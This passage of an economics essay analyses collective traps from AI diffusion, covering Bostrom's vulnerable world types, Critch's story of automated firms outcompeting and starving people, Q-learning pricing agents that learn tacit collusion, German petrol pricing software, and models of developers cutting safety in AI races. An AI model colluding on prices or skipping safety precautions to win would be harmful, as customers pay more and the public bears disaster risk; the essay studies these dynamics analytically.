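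Trust is also harder to maintain among many states. Suppose A has eight neighbours, each independently 95% likely to hold back, and a single neighbour with drones is enough to cause A the loss of 3. The chance that all eight hold back is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. This is just below two-thirds, so A would build drones, even though it would trust any one of these neighbours if that were its only neighbour.

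A changed payoff does something else. If surveyors find gas under the border, a state that is alone in having drones can take the field, which is worth 3. Subtracting the cost of the drones leaves it with 2 instead of −1:

| | B holds back | B builds drones |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| A builds drones | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

Trust no longer helps, because A does better by building even if it is certain that B will hold back, and the same is true for B. This is the same trap that the ten firms faced, here with two actors, a private gain of 2 and a harm of 3.

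The two problems need different remedies. Schelling thought communication might be enough to solve an assurance problem, since nobody has a reason to make the worse choice once everyone expects the better one. He added in a footnote that reliable weapons checks could help even where nobody could prohibit the weapons. A trap needs enforcement or a change in the payoffs, because an actor still gains by exploiting the others even when it is sure of their good intentions.

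Outsiders can't easily tell which game two states are in, because in either game both may end up armed and complaining about each other. Bob Work said the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first. A government in an assurance game would say this, but so might a government that meant to adopt them anyway.

### Tipping

In the ten-firm model, using the tool is worth 4.7 more than abstaining, no matter how many other firms use it. But the advantage often grows as more firms use the tool. Suppose customers gradually come to expect automated replies at midnight, and a firm gains −2 + 0.5*m* by using the tool rather than abstaining, where *m* is the number of other firms using it. Each firm that uses the tool still leaves every other firm 0.7 worse off.

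If three other firms use the tool, a firm does better to abstain (a payoff of −2.1 rather than −2.6). With four other users it is indifferent, and with five it does better to use the tool (−3.0 rather than −3.5). So if fewer than four firms try the tool, they will probably give it up, but if five adopt it, the rest will follow. All ten then end up with −3.8 each, when they would have had 0 if nobody had started. To return to 0, six firms would have to stop together before the other four would want to stop.

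Like the drone example before the gas discovery, this game has two equilibria, and a well-founded expectation about the others can settle which one the actors reach. But a single defection was enough to end the two states' restraint, whereas these firms can tolerate a few users. A small change can have a very large effect near the tipping point and almost none elsewhere. For example, four firms might use a tool for years without consequence before a fifth adopts it and the whole industry changes within months.

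The economists Heal and Kunreuther show that when choices reinforce one another, a group can also be tipped from one equilibrium to another that is better for everybody. Safer software might spread this way if each supplier that adopts it makes it cheaper for the next to do so. Someone still has to get enough actors to move together, because the first few lose by moving alone.

### A few powerful actors, or very many small ones

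The kind of danger also depends on the number of actors. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks which inventions could devastate civilisation by default, meaning in a world much like the present one. In such a world, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

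Two of Bostrom's types of vulnerability arise from incentives. In Type 2a, a few powerful actors can each cause devastation and have reason to do so. His example is a hypothetical Cold War in which nuclear missiles were easier to destroy on the ground, submarines easier to track, and launches harder to detect. Whichever side struck first would then have survived fairly unscathed, or at least thought it would. In Type 2b, many actors each have reason to do slight damage, and the damage adds up. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, in which ordinary driving and farming would heat the planet by 15 or 20°C.

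Under the trap condition, even harms that are trivial individually can leave everyone worse off. Suppose each of a million people gains 1 unit of welfare from an act that harms each of the others by 0.00001. No one would notice the harm from any single act, but together everyone else's acts reduce each person's welfare by about 10, compared with a gain of 1 from their own.

A first strike can fit either of the drone tables. If each side would strike only to avoid being struck, the two are in an assurance game, and Bostrom thinks mutual fear could easily start a war. But he also imagines a technology that makes conquest profitable again by making land or raw materials more valuable. A state might then attack a rival it knew to be peaceful.

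With incentives of Type 2a or 2b, an ordinary official or driver would do the damage for ordinary reasons. Bostrom contrasts these types with a world in which anybody could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The danger there would come from the rare person who wants to destroy a city despite great harm to himself, and it would grow because more people had the means.

The harm can also be uncertain. Bostrom supposes that the scientists of the Manhattan Project had found a 1% chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study could settle the question. They might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Germany would build one first. Nobody would have wanted the disaster, but Bostrom still counts the case as Type 2a because the rivalry would have given the scientists a reason to accept the risk on everyone's behalf. (Models of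 safety in technology races start from a similar choice.) He leaves open whether any technology of these kinds remains to be discovered, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none does.

### Does it matter who the actors are?

If incentives are strong enough, it may make little difference which firm or government responds to them. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) calls a process robust and agent-agnostic if it tends to run its course no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and the person in front may change several times without changing where they eat. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can be easier than keeping just one member away from the restaurant.

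Critch applies the idea to a story about an automated economy. In one version, companies first adopt software that replaces their managers, and later software that does engineering. In another, they replace the engineers first. In a third, banks also automate themselves to keep pace with their customers. In every version, companies that automate less fall behind their competitors. Eventually a network of companies runs without people and uses up resources that people need to live. Critch compares the competitive pressure to a control loop because it keeps correcting departures from the path to this outcome, no matter who makes them.

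He considers it valuable, and arguably necessary, both to try to make each AI system and each company care about human survival and to try to reduce the pressure on all of them. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, suggests, commenting as tkgilbert, looking at the structure of the market before looking at what particular firms might do. This includes whether the market has monopolies or unions and whether companies are likely to capture their regulator.

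The stories illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it, since Critch decided how each would end. One reader disputes the assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. The ten-firm model has the same weakness. An abstaining firm loses 6.3 a year when all the others use the tool, but a firm with large reserves or loyal customers might bear that loss for years, and competition would not force it to adopt the tool. The slow change inside hospitals and courts that Narayanan and Kapoor describe suggests that many organisations have this kind of slack.

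### How traps come apart

Economists object more generally that people in these situations talk to one another and usually have to meet again. The ten firms above chose only once, without communicating. Suppose instead that they choose every year, and that each holds back as long as all the others do but uses the tool permanently once any firm has used it. A firm that stops holding back gains 4.7 in the first year and loses 1.6 in every year after that.

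Let *δ* be the value a firm puts today on a dollar it will receive next year. The later losses are worth 1.6*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. They outweigh the gain of 4.7 if *δ* is at least 4.7/6.3, or about 0.75. In the general model, the threshold is *b*/[*c*(*n* − 1)], the private gain divided by the harm from everyone else. A firm that values next year's dollar at 90 cents would keep to the arrangement without a court or regulator having to enforce it.

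The result depends on how soon the others notice a breach. If they take *T* years, the condition becomes *δᵀ* ≥ 0.75. For the firm with *δ* = 0.9, a delay of two years gives 0.81, so it still does better by showing restraint, but a delay of three gives 0.73, so it does better by cheating. Others can easily see a mass of emails, but they may take much longer to find out whether a competitor has shortened its safety tests or whether an army lets software choose its targets.

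Mistakes can also end the arrangement. If each of the ten firms has a 1% chance a year of being wrongly taken for a cheat, and one such error is enough to end the arrangement, there is almost a 10% chance of collapse every year. With a more forgiving rule, the arrangement would survive more errors, but firms would also have less to lose by cheating.

Repeated dealings offer little protection when one side can win outright with a single move. A state that expects to destroy its rival's forces in a first strike has little reason to worry about later retaliation, and the same is true of a firm that expects to win the whole market. A company close to bankruptcy or a leader about to lose office may place a low value on the future, and so break an arrangement that suits everybody else.

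Bargaining can work even in a single round. When only one firm has the tool, the other nine lose 0.7 each. If they paid that firm 5 not to use it, or about 0.56 each, all ten would gain. To do this, the nine must know which firm is causing the harm and be able to hold it to its promise. They must also split the payment, although each would rather let the others pay.

Diffusion makes such a deal harder. Once a second and a third firm can use the tool, they can demand payment too, and someone might acquire it just to be paid not to use it. If all ten have it, a mutual promise not to use it would work better than payments, but each would be tempted to break it, as the members of the group of eight were. Institutions can address this problem by inspecting, settling disputes, or imposing charges or joint rules that change the payoffs.

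These remedies are most promising when the actors are few, can observe one another, and have much to lose. A handful of governments with power over the leading AI companies might agree on how to handle a threat to their own survival more easily than the whole world has agreed on carbon dioxide emissions. That advantage shrinks if small states and firms can match the leaders' capabilities. An anonymous user who downloads an open-weight model, for example, has no reputation to protect and takes no part in negotiations.

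### Three tests

When many people adopt a tool and come to regret it, the cause may be a trap, but they may also have misjudged the tool or fallen for advertising. Three observations would help tell these explanations apart.

One test of whether a tool's spread to rivals caused an actor's decision is whether the actor changes its behaviour when rivals gain access and its own access stays the same. State A passes this test because it held back until B could build drones. In the pure trap, each of the ten firms would use the tool whatever its rivals could do, so a firm can be in a trap even though the tool's spread to its rivals did not cause its decision. The test is hard to apply when a price cut gives everyone access at once. It is easier when a tool reaches one industry or country first, because researchers can then compare firms that have the same access but whose competitors' access differs.

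Another is whether actors want joint restraint but will not hold back alone. The hockey players' secret ballots are better evidence of this than public statements, because a firm may call for a general pause hoping that only its rivals will observe it. Answers that have financial consequences are better evidence still. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of this kind on social media use among US college students. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, TikTok and Instagram made the students better off. When the researchers included the harm to non-users, the result turned negative.

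In the Hamilton Project's account of the experiment, students would pay an average of $55 to keep their own access to TikTok for four weeks, but also an average of $24 to have it switched off for themselves and everyone else on their campus. If the ten-firm model applied, everyone else's use would do each student $79 of harm, compared with a $55 benefit from their own access. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later brief by the same researchers, reports that the students' most common reason for staying was the fear of missing out.

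Researchers have measured this trap, but it doesn't involve AI tools, and the students' answers about four weeks on one campus may not apply to firms. The harm here also comes from being left out, so it falls on people who abstain, whereas in the ten-firm model users and abstainers suffer alike. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), a related experiment, found that people valued other social apps much more if a ban was going to take everyone off TikTok at once than if they were leaving alone. So a person's refusal to quit alone tells us little about how they would feel if everyone quit. For the same reason, surveys that count how many firms use AI cannot show whether those firms are glad the tools exist.

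The remaining test is whether the outcome stays much the same when one actor is replaced. If a firm that will never use the tool replaces one of the ten, the other nine keep using it and lose 0.9 each instead of 1.6, while the newcomer loses 6.3. A change of chief executive or the failure of a leading company can test this in practice, as long as the pressures on the industry stay the same. The test works best for large groups. In the drone example before the gas discovery, one new leader whom the neighbour trusted might be enough to keep both states from arming, so an outcome that depends on who is in charge can still have structural causes.

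## What do firms do when their rivals get the same tool?

Fast automated tools spread through two markets before the current wave of AI, and economists have measured the effects. In share trading, firms spent more and more on speed to compete for the same profits. In small local markets for petrol in Germany, pricing software raised profit margins only where every station had it, and drivers there paid higher prices. The evidence on current AI is thinner. A theoretical model supports the main argument about layoffs, and the best evidence on hiring comes from one freelancing website.

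### Racing for the same prize

Futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index trade in Chicago, and funds that hold the index's shares trade on other exchanges. The two prices should move together, but when the futures price jumps, offers to sell the fund at the old price stay open for an instant. Whoever reaches them first can buy the fund cheaply and sell the futures at the new price, which economists call latency arbitrage. Trading firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and even space on the roofs of exchanges to reach these offers sooner.

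Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) found in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that this spending shortened the opportunities without making them less profitable. According to the Richmond Fed, the median opportunity in their study lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. A faster link doesn't change how often or how far the futures price moves, so gaps between the two prices keep appearing. Because an exchange handles orders one at a time, one firm would still take the profit even if ten firms with identical equipment saw the same news at the same instant.

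Budish and his co-authors put the value of this one trade at about $75 million a year. Suppose that five firms share it equally, at $15 million each, and that a faster link costs $10 million a year. A firm that buys the link alone takes the whole trade and nets $65 million. If its four rivals already have the link, the firm makes nothing without it and $5 million with it. So all five buy, and each ends up with $5 million instead of $15 million. If the next improvement costs another $10 million a year, five firms that all bought it would each lose $5 million, but three firms splitting the trade could still make $5 million each. A race like this can leave a market with only a few fast firms.

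Ordinary market data show who won a race but not who lost, because they omit failed orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, got around this by obtaining the full message traffic between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the 350 largest listed British companies over nine weeks in 2015. These messages included failed attempts to trade on an outdated price or to withdraw one.

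"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found 537 races a day between trading firms in the average large company's shares, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of cases, the winner's message had arrived slightly later than a rival's, and small random delays inside the exchange's computers decided the result. An average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money when measured one second later. But races made up roughly 22% of trading volume in these shares. Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of race losses.

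Other investors bear the cost of these races. Anyone who offers to buy or sell at a stated price risks a faster firm taking the offer before it can be changed when the market moves, and so quotes everyone a slightly worse price. Aquilina and his co-authors estimate that this works like a tax of about 0.005%, or £50 on a £1 million trade. They calculate that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of trading against such offers by 17%. Their figure of $5 billion a year for the world's share markets is less certain, because it extends the London results to exchanges they did not observe. The waste they describe comes from competition over the last few millionths of a second, and they accept that the move from trading floors to computers made trading cheaper overall.

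In this market, a firm that already has the fastest link has little reason to buy a faster one until a rival catches up, so the spread of each generation of equipment leads firms to buy the next. Replacing one firm with a more restrained one would change little, because the exchange would still reward whoever came first. It is less clear whether the fast firms would vote for a joint speed limit, since the few that dominate may do better in an expensive race than in a cheap one that anybody can enter.

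### When every petrol station has pricing software

Pricing software can make firms compete less. To see how, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set simulated sellers against each other, in most cases two at a time. Each used Q-learning, a simple kind of AI that learns by trial and error. The program keeps a table of estimates, one for each price it could charge after each pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 such pairs, and so 3,375 estimates. After every round the program updates one of them:

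new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best estimate for the next round)

Here *α* sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and *δ* is the value today of a dollar earned next round. The program mostly picks prices at random at first, and later mostly picks the price with the highest estimate.

The program can learn not to undercut. Suppose a seller earns 3 a round while both prices stay high, which is worth 60 in total when *δ* is 0.95. If it undercuts, it earns 4 this round, but its rival retaliates and earnings from the next round on are then worth only 40. The program's estimate for cutting the price settles at 4 + 0.95 × 40, or 42. Its estimate for keeping the price high settles at 3 + 0.95 × 60, or 60, so it keeps the price high.

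The simulated sellers learned to punish price cuts. They charged less for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. Their profits reached 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, although nobody had told them to collude and they could not communicate. When Calvano's team made the programs short-sighted, with a discount factor *δ* of 0.35, the gain fell to 16%, and the coarse grid of prices could by itself account for a gain of about 12%. Programs with no memory of past prices also gained little. These results are good evidence that the threat of punishment kept prices high. The gains were smaller with more sellers but still substantial with three or four.

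The ten firms described earlier could sustain restraint in the same way. Their restraint would spare customers many emails, but when sellers hold back from price cuts, customers pay more.

The programs learned slowly, taking 850,000 rounds on average to settle down at mid-range settings. A petrol station that changed its price ten times a day would need more than 230 years to go through that many. The simulated prices began to rise much earlier, and commercial software starts from historical data rather than from nothing. Still, the simulations can't show that real sellers would reach the same outcome, so evidence from real markets is more valuable.

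*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations don't announce that they have bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from abrupt changes in how each one set prices, a method two of them describe in Clark and Ershov (2023). They measured how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, how it reacted to changes in crude oil prices, and how it reacted to changes in local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within the same four weeks. About a fifth of stations met that standard, most of them in the summer of 2017.

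Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. For example, a manager might buy it because a new housing estate is bringing in customers, and profits would then have risen anyway. The study therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign that headquarters was encouraging adoption, perhaps with subsidies. That encouragement should have little to do with any one station's surroundings. But if a brand introduced the software alongside another national change, such as a new loyalty scheme, the estimated effect of the software could include the effect of that change too.

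On this basis, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. The margin is the pump price minus the station's costs, so if it were 8 cents a litre, a 15% rise would add about 1 cent to the price. In the published results, the increase appears only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Stations in markets where all had adopted also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut at once, which looks like the punishment in the simulations, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

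These findings do not prove that the software colludes. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies involved. They also could not observe whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier's program. If the stations did, the supplier might be coordinating prices by pooling its customers' data, and a regulator would need a different remedy than for independent programs that learn to retaliate. Competition law may not cover independent programs, since most countries' rules focus on communication between competitors, and there may be none in this case.

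This case gives the clearest evidence in this section that a rival's adoption matters. A station's own software did little for its margins until its neighbours had it too. The stations gain when all of them adopt, so they are not in a collective trap, but drivers would be better off if none did. One holdout also matters far more here than among the ten firms. The published results suggest that if one of two stations in a town went back to setting prices by hand, the extra margin would disappear, and drivers at both stations would benefit.

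### Layoffs and lost customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competition leads firms to automate too much even when they all foresee the harm. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings in wages. The worker then has less to spend, but the lost sales are spread across every firm in the market, so the firm that automated bears only a small part of them.

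The basic model has *N* identical firms in one sector. Each task takes one worker at a wage *w*, or AI at a lower cost *c*, so automating it saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Each further task is harder to automate, at a rate set by *k*. Displaced workers recover a fraction *η* of their lost income through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the sector's products, while owners spend nothing there. Wages and output stay fixed, and all firms sell at one price. Knowing all of this, the firms decide once, at the same time, how many tasks to automate.

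For each task that a firm automates, the sector loses sales of

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*,

and the firm itself loses only *ℓ*/*N*. It goes on automating until the saving from one more task, minus its own share of the lost sales, no longer covers the difficulty of automating it. The share of tasks it automates is therefore (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*. If the firms could decide together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss and automate only (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. (Neither share can go below zero or above one.) The difference is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which grows with the number of firms. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales and so would not automate too much, by this standard.

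Suppose that there are seven firms, the wage is $50,000 and AI does the same task for $15,000. Displaced workers recover 30% of their income, and workers spend half their income in the sector. Each automated task then saves $35,000 and costs the sector $17,500 in sales, of which the firm bears $2,500. If *k* is also $50,000, the model gives these results:

| | Tasks automated | Profit gained per original job | Wage income lost |
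|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | $0 | 0% |
| Firms decide together | 35% | about $3,060 | 24.5% |
| Firms decide separately | 65% | about $810 | 45.5% |

In this example, competition costs the owners most of their gain from AI, and workers lose almost twice as much income as they would if the firms decided together. The firms use AI too much, but they are not in a collective trap, because they still make more than they would have without it.

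Firms are truly trapped if AI is only slightly cheaper than people and easy to install. If AI costs $40,000 a task and *k* is zero, each automated job saves a firm $10,000, and its own share of the lost sales is $2,500, so every firm automates everything. Each firm also loses $15,000 in sales per job because of the other six, which leaves it $7,500 per job worse off than before. If the price of AI then falls to $15,000 a task, full automation saves the owners $35,000 per job and costs them $17,500 in lost sales, so they come out ahead, but the workers are still out of a job.

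Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach a gloomier conclusion about better AI, but they consider a different kind of improvement. In an extension of the model, AI raises what each firm can produce. Each firm then automates more in the hope of taking market share from the others, but none gains any because they all do the same.

How well this applies to a real economy depends on how broad the sector is and where owners spend their profits. Workers who lose their jobs at a software company spend very little of their income on software, so *λ* is tiny if the sector is narrow. It could reach a half only if the sector included much of the economy, but then the assumption that owners spend nothing in it is less plausible. When the extensions let owners spend some of their profits there, the excess shrinks but doesn't disappear.

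Another assumption is that displaced workers recover less than all of their income. If they moved to better-paid jobs, *η* would be above 1 and the result would reverse. Firms would automate too little, because each would ignore part of the extra spending it created. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely for now, because workers displaced in the past have had large and lasting losses of earnings.

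The firms in the model also decide only once, while real firms can see one another's layoffs and respond over many years. In the example of the trap, an agreement to show restraint would hold without outside enforcement if firms valued next year's dollar at 50 cents or more and could punish a defector immediately. That would still be difficult to arrange among thousands of firms, but the paper's claim that no voluntary agreement can enforce itself depends on the assumption that firms decide only once.

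The paper cites the payments company Block as evidence that firms are moving in this direction. Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. This shows that managers expect AI to replace people, or at least say so to investors, but not that they are cutting more jobs than would be best for firms as a group.

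Dorsey's prediction wouldn't matter to a firm in the model either. Its best level of automation is the same whether or not its rivals automate, so their access to AI harms it without changing its decision. If one firm were replaced with a more cautious one, the other six would still automate 65% of their tasks. A secret ballot of chief executives on a joint limit on automation would show better than layoff announcements whether they think layoffs are destroying their own customers' incomes. If they do, they should vote for the limit even while planning cuts of their own.

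### What a good cover letter used to show

AI tools can also spread among the people a firm is choosing between. Employers on Freelancer.com, a website for one-off digital jobs, receive about 60 applications within a few minutes of posting, according to the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* Each application contains an asking price and a short written proposal. Before AI could write the proposal, tailoring it to the job took effort, which more able workers found easier or more worthwhile. Employers could therefore learn something about a worker from a careful proposal, even if the job required no writing.

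Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured what happened to that information in the market for coding jobs. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the advertised job, and click records to estimate how long the worker spent on it. Before language models became common, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher helped a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less, in a market where asking prices ranged from $30 to $250. Higher scores also predicted that the worker would complete the job.

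Afterwards, employers paid much less attention to the scores, which no longer predicted whether the hired worker would finish the job. The website introduced its own AI tool in April 2023. Among proposals written with that tool, the better-tailored ones tended to come from workers who had spent less time on them.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market using data from before language models, then simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information at all. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, because workers who could no longer show their quality had to compete on price. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because applicants no longer spent time writing. Nobody has observed hiring shift by these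 amounts in a real market.

Other studies suggest that the signal need not vanish. In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), Cui, Dias and Ye studied the same website and found that workers with access to its AI tool wrote better-tailored letters and heard back from employers more often. Weaker writers improved their letters the most. In *Labor market signals* (2026), by contrast, language models improved cover letters without bringing applicants more interviews, because they mostly improved standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued good letters written by people more.

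The economist Bo Cowgill says in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode about his research, that AI can hide differences in skill under some conditions and reveal them more clearly under others. If the best workers also get the most out of AI, for instance, their applications could stand out more.

An applicant who gives up the tool alone will look careless beside dozens of polished rivals, and the choice would make no difference to the employer's problem, because about 59 other applicants would remain. In the simulation, a joint ban wouldn't benefit everyone. The strongest applicants would want one, but the weakest would lose by it, and employers would be little affected, since the lower wages that came with AI roughly made up for hiring less able people. The simulated fall in wages also shows how rivals' access can affect a worker who doesn't use the tool. A good programmer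 who always wrote her own proposals may have to lower her price once everyone else's look as good as hers.

### Must a firm adopt or be undercut?

*Adopt or Be Undercut* (Ziekenoppasser-Powell, 2026) argues that firms have no real choice about adopting AI. In its account, company directors have a duty to run the business efficiently, and once similar firms have used AI to cut costs, those lower costs become the benchmark for everyone. Firms that don't adopt AI eventually leave the market. The paper's sketches of the UK courts, content distribution and knowledge services make this process plausible but don't measure how common it is.

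An example shows when he would be right. Suppose a firm sells a product for $100 that costs $95 to make, and AI could do tasks that account for a fifth of that cost, or $19. If AI makes those tasks 10% cheaper, a rival can lower its price by $1.90 and keep its own margin. The firm can match that price without adopting AI and still earn $3.10 per sale. If AI halves the cost of the tasks, the rival can lower its price by $9.50, and a firm that matches it without AI loses $4.50 per sale. The firm can match its rival's price without losing money as long as AI cuts the cost of those tasks by less than about 26%.

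This assumes that the rival passes the whole saving on to customers and that customers will switch for a lower price. A rival that keeps the saving as profit puts no immediate pressure on its competitors. A firm that adopts late can also learn from the early adopters' expensive mistakes.

The two older markets only partly support the claim. At the German petrol stations, the software raised margins instead of starting a price war, and about four-fifths of stations showed no sign of adopting it. In London share trading, traders outside the six most active firms supplied about 58% of the offers that racers picked off. They can stay in business because the prices they quote to everyone already allow for those losses, even though share trading should be much harder on holdouts. In one version of the theory, a slow firm loses every race over its own offers. In the layoff model, every firm sells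 at the same price, so a firm that automates less earns less but isn't undercut and doesn't lose its customers.

The low share of adopters in the Census surveys is hard to reconcile with a general rule that firms must adopt current AI at once. But an average can hide industries where firms that haven't adopted it are already in trouble. A better test would compare firms with the same access to AI to see whether those with better-equipped competitors lose sales or adopt sooner.

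The claim could also become true because people believe it. If enough directors treat their competitors' adoption as the standard, a director who holds out has more to explain to shareholders when something goes wrong, even if the tool saves little. Each adoption then makes the next one more likely, as in the tipping example with automated replies. A firm in that position is responding to real pressure, but it can't infer from that pressure whether the tool works.

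When a firm really is undercut, the public may have nothing to worry about. If a rival halves the cost of some tasks and charges $9.50 less, the holdout's loss is the ordinary result of competition, and customers are better off. Protecting the holdout would make those customers pay more. It would be different if the rival had cut its costs by skipping checks that customers can't see, because they would be taking a risk without knowing it.

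In the measured cases, competition is less benign than this. Investors gain nothing when a firm wins a trading race by a few millionths of a second, and the money spent on winning is mostly wasted. When every petrol station adopts the pricing software, the stations gain at drivers' expense. Weaker freelancers gain roughly what stronger ones lose, and workers are matched to jobs somewhat less well.

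The layoff model is the hardest to judge because it leaves out the gains to some buyers. Its firms lose revenue because the price falls while output stays the same, so buyers get the same goods for less money. A pensioner whose income has not changed would be better off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add up profits and wages and find that owners and workers both lose, which follows from their assumptions. But their sum doesn't include what other buyers save, so some of what they call deadweight loss may be a transfer to those buyers.

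## Do AI developers take more risk because of one another?

An AI developer can release its product sooner by shortening its safety tests, and its customers can't easily tell that it has done so. Two formal models show how rivalry could push developers or states to make that choice, though their results differ on whether a closer race is more dangerous. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both include clauses that depend on what rivals do. But in 2026 both companies stopped or delayed some of their training without waiting for others to do the same, which is hard to explain as a simple race to the bottom.

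### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

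Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. (A team may know its budget but not how hard the problem will be.) If one team cuts its safety level *s* by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* to it, so it gains 0.01*s* on average. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its average payoff by 0.005. The cut therefore benefits the team as long as *s* is above 0.5. Both teams end up with a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

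With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time. A team then loses only 0.002 on average from the same cut in safety, and it benefits from further cuts until safety has fallen to 0.2, which makes the risk 80%. Teams with more rivals are more careless because each is less likely to win, and only the winner's carelessness matters.

Teams can take more risk when they know how capable their rivals are. Suppose all teams can see that the leader is 0.3 more capable than the next team. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by going just below 0.2, and it would rather have that chance of success than lose. So the leader cuts its own safety level to 0.3, where the rival could win only by giving up all precautions. With two teams, the average gap is a third, so the average risk is 67%. With five, the average gap between the top two is a sixth, so the average risk is 83%.

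The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks of disaster when enmity is 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A higher *µ* means that skill matters more and skipping precautions matters less. At *µ* = 2, two teams that know nothing take every precaution, but they accept a 42% risk once they can see each other's progress. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. When *µ* is 1, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk for teams that know nothing from 50% to zero with two teams, and from 80% to 60% with five.

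Adding teams can reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five than among two. With *µ* at 6 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. This holds only if skill matters far more than caution and developers know little about one another, but public test scores now give every developer a fair idea of how close the others are.

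Capability diffusion adds teams and narrows the gap between the best two, so in most versions of this model it raises the risk. But the size of the effect depends on the strong assumptions that there is a single prize, that teams choose only once, and that no team suffers for an accident before the race ends. Real developers release a model every few months and share the market, so a developer that comes second can still earn a lot, and one that causes a scandal faces the consequences. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy, which lowers the risk in their model, can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

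### When the laggard gambles

In that race, a team's skill helps it win but doesn't make a given design safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper about rival states, assumes that knowledge both helps a state win and makes a given design safer. Two states gradually learn about a risky technology, such as a new autonomous weapon. In each period, they can wait, deploy the most powerful version they know how to build, or deploy a weaker version that they understand better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely and win. Before that, any deployment may succeed, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that hurts both states.

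A much simpler example than the full model shows why a state that is behind might not wait. Suppose the state rates winning as 0, losing as 0.8 and a disaster as 1, where higher is worse. If it deploys its only version of the technology, it has a 50% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 30% chance that nothing happens and it loses. The average rating for deploying is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.44. If waiting means certain defeat, its rating is 0.8, so the state deploys.

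The laggard would wait if the loss from being beaten were only 0.2, because the loss from deploying would then be 0.26. It would also wait if its technology had only a 3% chance of winning, even if the loss from being beaten were 0.8. So a laggard is dangerous when being beaten would hurt it badly and its current technology has a real chance of winning.

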